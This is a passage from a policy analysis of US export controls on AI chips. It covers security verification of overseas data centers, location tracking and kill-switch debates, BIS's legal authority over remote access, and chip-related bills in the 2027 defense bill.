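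Inspectors can confirm that guards, locks and staff records exist, but not that nobody has copied a model, since a copy leaves the original in place. An agreement could therefore require regular tests by hired hackers, with the results going to both governments. The strictest audits would add short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and the dismantling of sample hardware. The specialists Ansari cites don't consider these feasible yet.

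Washington has more leverage if the two sides settle the security standard before it approves the chips. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the security requirements (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

### If the host government is the problem

A host government could seize a data center, order employees to hand over a model, or use the chips for surveillance or weapons. The safeguards against these actions are mostly legal and commercial.

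One safeguard is to have American companies run the data centers. They would choose the customers and vet the staff, and US courts could punish them for violations. Washington can verify this from contracts and staff records. But the data centers would still be on foreign soil, where local police can enter them and local employees must obey local law.

The agreement could also reserve part of the computing power for American or other approved customers, which auditors could verify from billing records. But the remaining share could still be large. If the agreement reserved 80 percent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the host's own companies could use the other 20,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about five months. The reservation would also have no effect if the host government seized the site.

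Washington's strongest sanction today is to stop further deliveries, which can happen quickly. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Halting shipments to a whole country also hurts buyers who have done nothing wrong. An agreement could avoid some of this harm by specifying which violations lead to a suspension, such as refusing an inspection, and which buyers it affects.

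Suspending deliveries works best if the chips arrive in stages. If a country is due 100,000 chips in ten equal batches, Washington can withhold 90,000 for a violation after the first batch, but only 10,000 for one after the ninth. Washington should therefore inspect often before most of the chips have arrived.

A remote off-switch would still work after the chips are delivered. In one design, each chip needs a regularly renewed digital license and drops to 1 percent of its normal speed when the license expires. Ansari rates this as being at the research stage and considers the political obstacle greater than the technical one, because few governments would let another country switch off their data centers. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

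### What chipmakers and buyers object to

#### Security holes

Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a good argument against off-switches, since anyone who gained control of one could disable chips in hospitals and laboratories as well as smuggled ones.

The security objection to kill switches is much weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to disable a chip. The Chip Security Act, the pending bill on location checks, would not require a kill switch, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters a chip can verify its location without becoming less secure. Some risk remains because, as CSIS notes, any program that regularly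 contacts an outside server gives attackers a target. But Nvidia evidently considers that risk acceptable, since it now requires such a program itself.

#### Privacy

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that a signal-delay check reveals neither a customer's work nor the chip's exact location. That is true of the basic check, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use, errors and how busy the chips are. A competitor with this data could tell when a company was training a new model. An agreement could avoid most of this problem by requiring only the chip's identity and response time.

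#### Sovereignty

Buyers may not want a foreign government to monitor their data centers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over allegations of backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach, and other countries may share the concern.

Supporters answer that the owner of the chips, not the US government, would prove where they are. That helps, but an owner who would lose access to new chips by refusing isn't completely free to refuse. Joint inspections would be a better answer, because the host government could run the landmark servers with BIS and see every result, much as countries consent to IAEA inspections. However, the host might warn a favored company, so the US government would still need some way to check for itself.

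#### Feasibility

CSIS doubts that location checks would work in practice. Some data centers have no internet connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may be unplugged rather than smuggled. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it would allow on-site audits of offline data centers. CSIS also notes that hardware changes usually take two to three years, but supporters of using signal delay to check location think a software update would be enough, and Nvidia's product suggests they are right.

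False alarms are a more serious problem. About 1.1 million of Nvidia's 2026 chips will go to countries other than the United States and China, according to the estimate in the previous section. If 1 percent of them failed to reply on a given day, someone would have to account for 11,000 chips. BIS can't investigate that many, so the data centers would have to explain most of the missed replies, and BIS or the host government would check a random sample of the explanations.

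## What legal force do the controls and agreements have?

The controls on AI chips are binding law, but the administration can make, suspend or repeal them without asking Congress. The chip agreements with other governments have less legal force. They take effect only through licenses and rules that BIS can change, and no law sets minimum terms for them. Congressional leaders plan to add three bills to the annual defense bill that would write some of the controls on China into statute, so only Congress could remove them.

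### Who can make or stop a control

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress delegated much of that power over civilian goods to the president and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through BIS. BIS cites two sections of the act as authority for its rules. Section 1753 lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. Section 1754 lets it list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, restrict shipments to them, and take any other necessary action that no law prohibits. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, but it binds companies because BIS issued it under this act.

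Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they issue a final one. The 2018 act exempts BIS from that procedure, so BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS considers comments. It did this in October 2022 and November 2026.

The same exemption prevents companies from using the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a BIS rule as arbitrary or badly reasoned. They can still argue that the rule violates the Constitution or that BIS went entirely beyond its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds.

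BIS can stop a control as quickly as it can impose one. It suspended its September 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies about six weeks after publishing it. Crowell & Moring's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* links the latest extension of that suspension to an extension of the US-China trade truce. BIS had presented the rule as a security measure, but the administration then used it as leverage in trade negotiations.

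Congress can overturn a recent rule with a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. It has not overturned any of the chip rules this way.

### Does the 2018 act cover rented chips?

The act covers exports, reexports and transfers of an "item", which means a commodity, software or technology. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia sends data over the internet and gets back the results, so it receives none of these.

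BIS long accepted this reasoning. It applied the reasoning to services that stored customers' data or ran programs on it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), and restated its position when a company asked about software that customers use online without downloading (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). Much of the cloud software business relies on this guidance.

Commentators on both sides of the debate over controlling rented chips agreed that existing law did not cover remote use. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued that BIS had based its 2009 opinion on definitions in the statute, so a new control would break with established policy rather than close a loophole. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter controls, wrote in June that BIS had no authority to require a license when foreign adversaries train models on American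 chips remotely.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish. The House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes the vote partly to the controls on advanced chips, which had drawn attention to a perceived gap in BIS's powers.

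The bill's sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, offered it again in June as an amendment to the defense bill. Lawler (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition includes access that results from negligence. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text the U.S. House of Representatives passed also requires Commerce to tell Congress about planned rules, but not to get its approval.

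IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a narrower Senate text. It covers only cloud infrastructure services that give foreign persons of concern access to items on the Commerce Control List. IAPS adds that the bill could change how BIS treats remote use of chip design software and AI models. The bill has not become law.

WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. This weakens BIS's case but doesn't defeat it, because agencies often support bills that would remove doubt about powers they believe they have, and courts usually give little weight to Congress's failure to pass a bill.

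#### BIS's argument for the November rule

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the license requirement for chips sent abroad for companies headquartered in China. It ties the control to the movement and use of the chips and does not claim authority over cloud services in general. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule therefore narrows the older guidance considerably but does not overturn it.

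This argument works well for new shipments. A supplier that sends 5,000 B300s to a data center in Johor is exporting or reexporting an item, and the 2018 act expressly lets BIS restrict shipments for particular end uses. The 2009 opinion doesn't conflict with this because it covered the service, not the delivery of the hardware.

BIS's argument is less convincing when an operator already has the chips and then accepts a large Chinese customer. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer and can argue that training models for a Chinese company is a new end use. The operator can answer that it is still the user and is still selling computing power, as before. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

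BIS's legal case is weakest against operators that continue to serve the large Chinese customers they had before November 19, because nothing about the chips or their use has changed. BIS can still refuse to license more chips for such an operator, and that threat may be enough to make it comply.

Companies also have a good defense if BIS seeks penalties for earlier deals under its new reading of the 2023 headquarters provision. The National Law Review notes that the provision did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service, and courts are reluctant to uphold penalties when an agency gave no fair warning of what it prohibited.

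Courts may not rule on these legal questions for years because, as with the chip tariff, the companies with the most at stake depend on licenses from the government they would have to sue. The questions are more likely to come up as a defense in an enforcement case.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 may also give the president authority, since it allows restrictions on many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Commerce Department relied on it in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Unlike the November rule, a control under that act could cover chips rented from data centers in Virginia.

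### What a chip agreement commits each side to

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The president can also make executive agreements, many of which bind the United States under international law without a Senate vote. Political commitments, which the president can make too, are not legally binding. The Senate has not voted on the agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Neither government has published the full text of its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the parties intended to be legally bound.

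Congress may know more about these agreements than the public does. A 2022 law requires the State Department to give congressional leaders the texts of binding agreements and important nonbinding ones. The department must also publish most of these texts, with exceptions for classified material.

Even a binding executive agreement would almost certainly not let the UAE ask a US court to order chip deliveries. The UAE's access depends on BIS licenses and the July 2026 BIS rule for approved Emirati recipients. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and it can amend the rule. A president who takes office in January 2029 could end the arrangement without a vote in Congress.

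The UAE's commitment is no more secure. Its ten-year investment pledge extends well beyond the current US administration, and US courts could not force the country to pay. Microsoft's right to take G42 to arbitration is a stronger remedy.

A flexible policy lets the US government respond quickly to a violation and adjust the terms as chips improve. But it also gives buyers a reason to import as many chips as possible before the policy changes.

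### How arms sales and nuclear exports differ

Congress has a formal role in two other kinds of sensitive exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress before approving arms sales above certain values. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States needs an agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel.

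| | Major arms sale | Section 123 nuclear agreement | Chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional review | Usually 30 days; 15 for NATO members and some other allies | 90 days of continuous session | None |
| Minimum conditions in the law | Limits on use and resale; adequate security | Nine for most countries, including inspections | None |
| How Congress can stop it | A joint resolution, subject to veto | A joint resolution, or by withholding approval if the president has waived a condition | A new law, subject to veto |

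Congress's review of arms sales is weaker than it looks. Congress could once block a sale without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ended this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Since then, Congress has needed two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale over the president's objection, and it has never done so. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the review of about $8 billion in arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. Lawmakers have more influence before the State Department formally notifies Congress of a sale. By custom, the department first consults the leaders of the foreign affairs committees, who can delay the sale for months.

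The nuclear law gives Congress more control because it fixes the terms in advance. The partner must accept international inspections, protect the material, and promise not to use it for explosives or any other military purpose. It needs US consent to pass the material to another country, enrich it or reprocess it. If the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied. An agreement that meets all the conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. If the president exempts the partner from a condition, the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it. Exporters of reactors and fuel still need licenses once an agreement is in effect.

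The UAE signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a section 123 agreement, in 2009. Its text is public, it binds both countries for 30 years, and in it the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The chip framework the two governments announced in 2025 has none of these features, as far as is publicly known.

#### What would work for chips

Congress could copy the basic structure of the nuclear law by requiring a few safeguards, such as physical security, access for inspectors, and US consent before resale, in every agreement for very large purchases. The president could negotiate additional terms freely but would need a vote of Congress to waive a required one. At a threshold of 200,000 chips, only about five agreements a year might need review, which Congress could manage. BIS would still license the shipments.

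Some parts of nuclear agreements would not transfer well to chips. Nuclear agreements rely on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no international body inspects AI data centers. Requiring consent before resale is a strong safeguard for uranium, which is useful only to someone who has it, but a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Abu Dhabi remotely. A right to demand the chips back would lose value quickly, since newer chips would soon outperform them. It would also depend on the cooperation of a government that had just broken its promises.

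The 90-day review is also too slow, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year. Days when Congress is in a long recess don't count, so the review can take much longer than three months. Congress would do better to approve the conditions and a limit on total processing performance (TPP) than to approve particular chip models.

### The bills before Congress

Representative Brian Mast's original AI Overwatch Act borrowed from the arms sales law. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China, and Congress could block a license with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

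Such a review would be practical for China, since companies filed only 54 applications in the six months covered by the committee's published records. Blocking a license would be much harder. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if they all voted together.

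The version headed for the defense bill goes further and, Eastland reports, would bar sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026 and took effect at once, the ban would last until at least June 2028. BIS already presumes it will deny such sales, so the immediate effect would be small, but the administration could no longer offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks. The H200, which is a generation older, would apparently fall outside the ban.

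This version also has provisions against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The White House added them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If the provisions give BIS explicit authority over remote access, they will settle most of the dispute about the November rule, at least for the future.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia already requires tracking software for many foreign cloud companies, but it can drop that requirement at any time. The act would make tracking a legal duty and extend it to AMD and other chipmakers.

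The MATCH Act covers the machines China needs to make its own chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies over tighter controls on companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The administration would then have to impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories, while the current one would let them do so with US permission. The Dutch government has a lot to lose in those negotiations because ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

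#### How close they are to becoming law

The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff notes that the House bill had no comparable chip restrictions. The Senate had failed a week earlier to begin debate on its own bill, which probably explains why The Korea Times describes all three measures as part of the Senate version, while Kasanmascheff calls the chip ban a proposed amendment.

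Eastland reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills in the final package. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed the day before. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it, so the length of the ban could still change. Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills when The Korea Times reported on them in November, although his officials had worked on the wording.

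Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, but disputes unrelated to chips can delay it. Twelve senators want leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before new members take office on January 3, 2027, the new Congress will have to start again, with a Democratic majority whose House leader supports the chip provisions.

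A similar measure, Indiana Republican Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage last year. It would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the defense bill. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China also protects US buyers' orders, but BIS can delete that condition without a vote in Congress.

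As reported, none of the three bills would require Congress to review chip agreements with the Gulf states or set minimum terms for them.

A statute's force also depends on whether the president enforces it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its US business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. He could do the same with a ban on Blackwell sales. Nvidia would take a serious risk by relying on such an order, because the next administration might not honor it and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.
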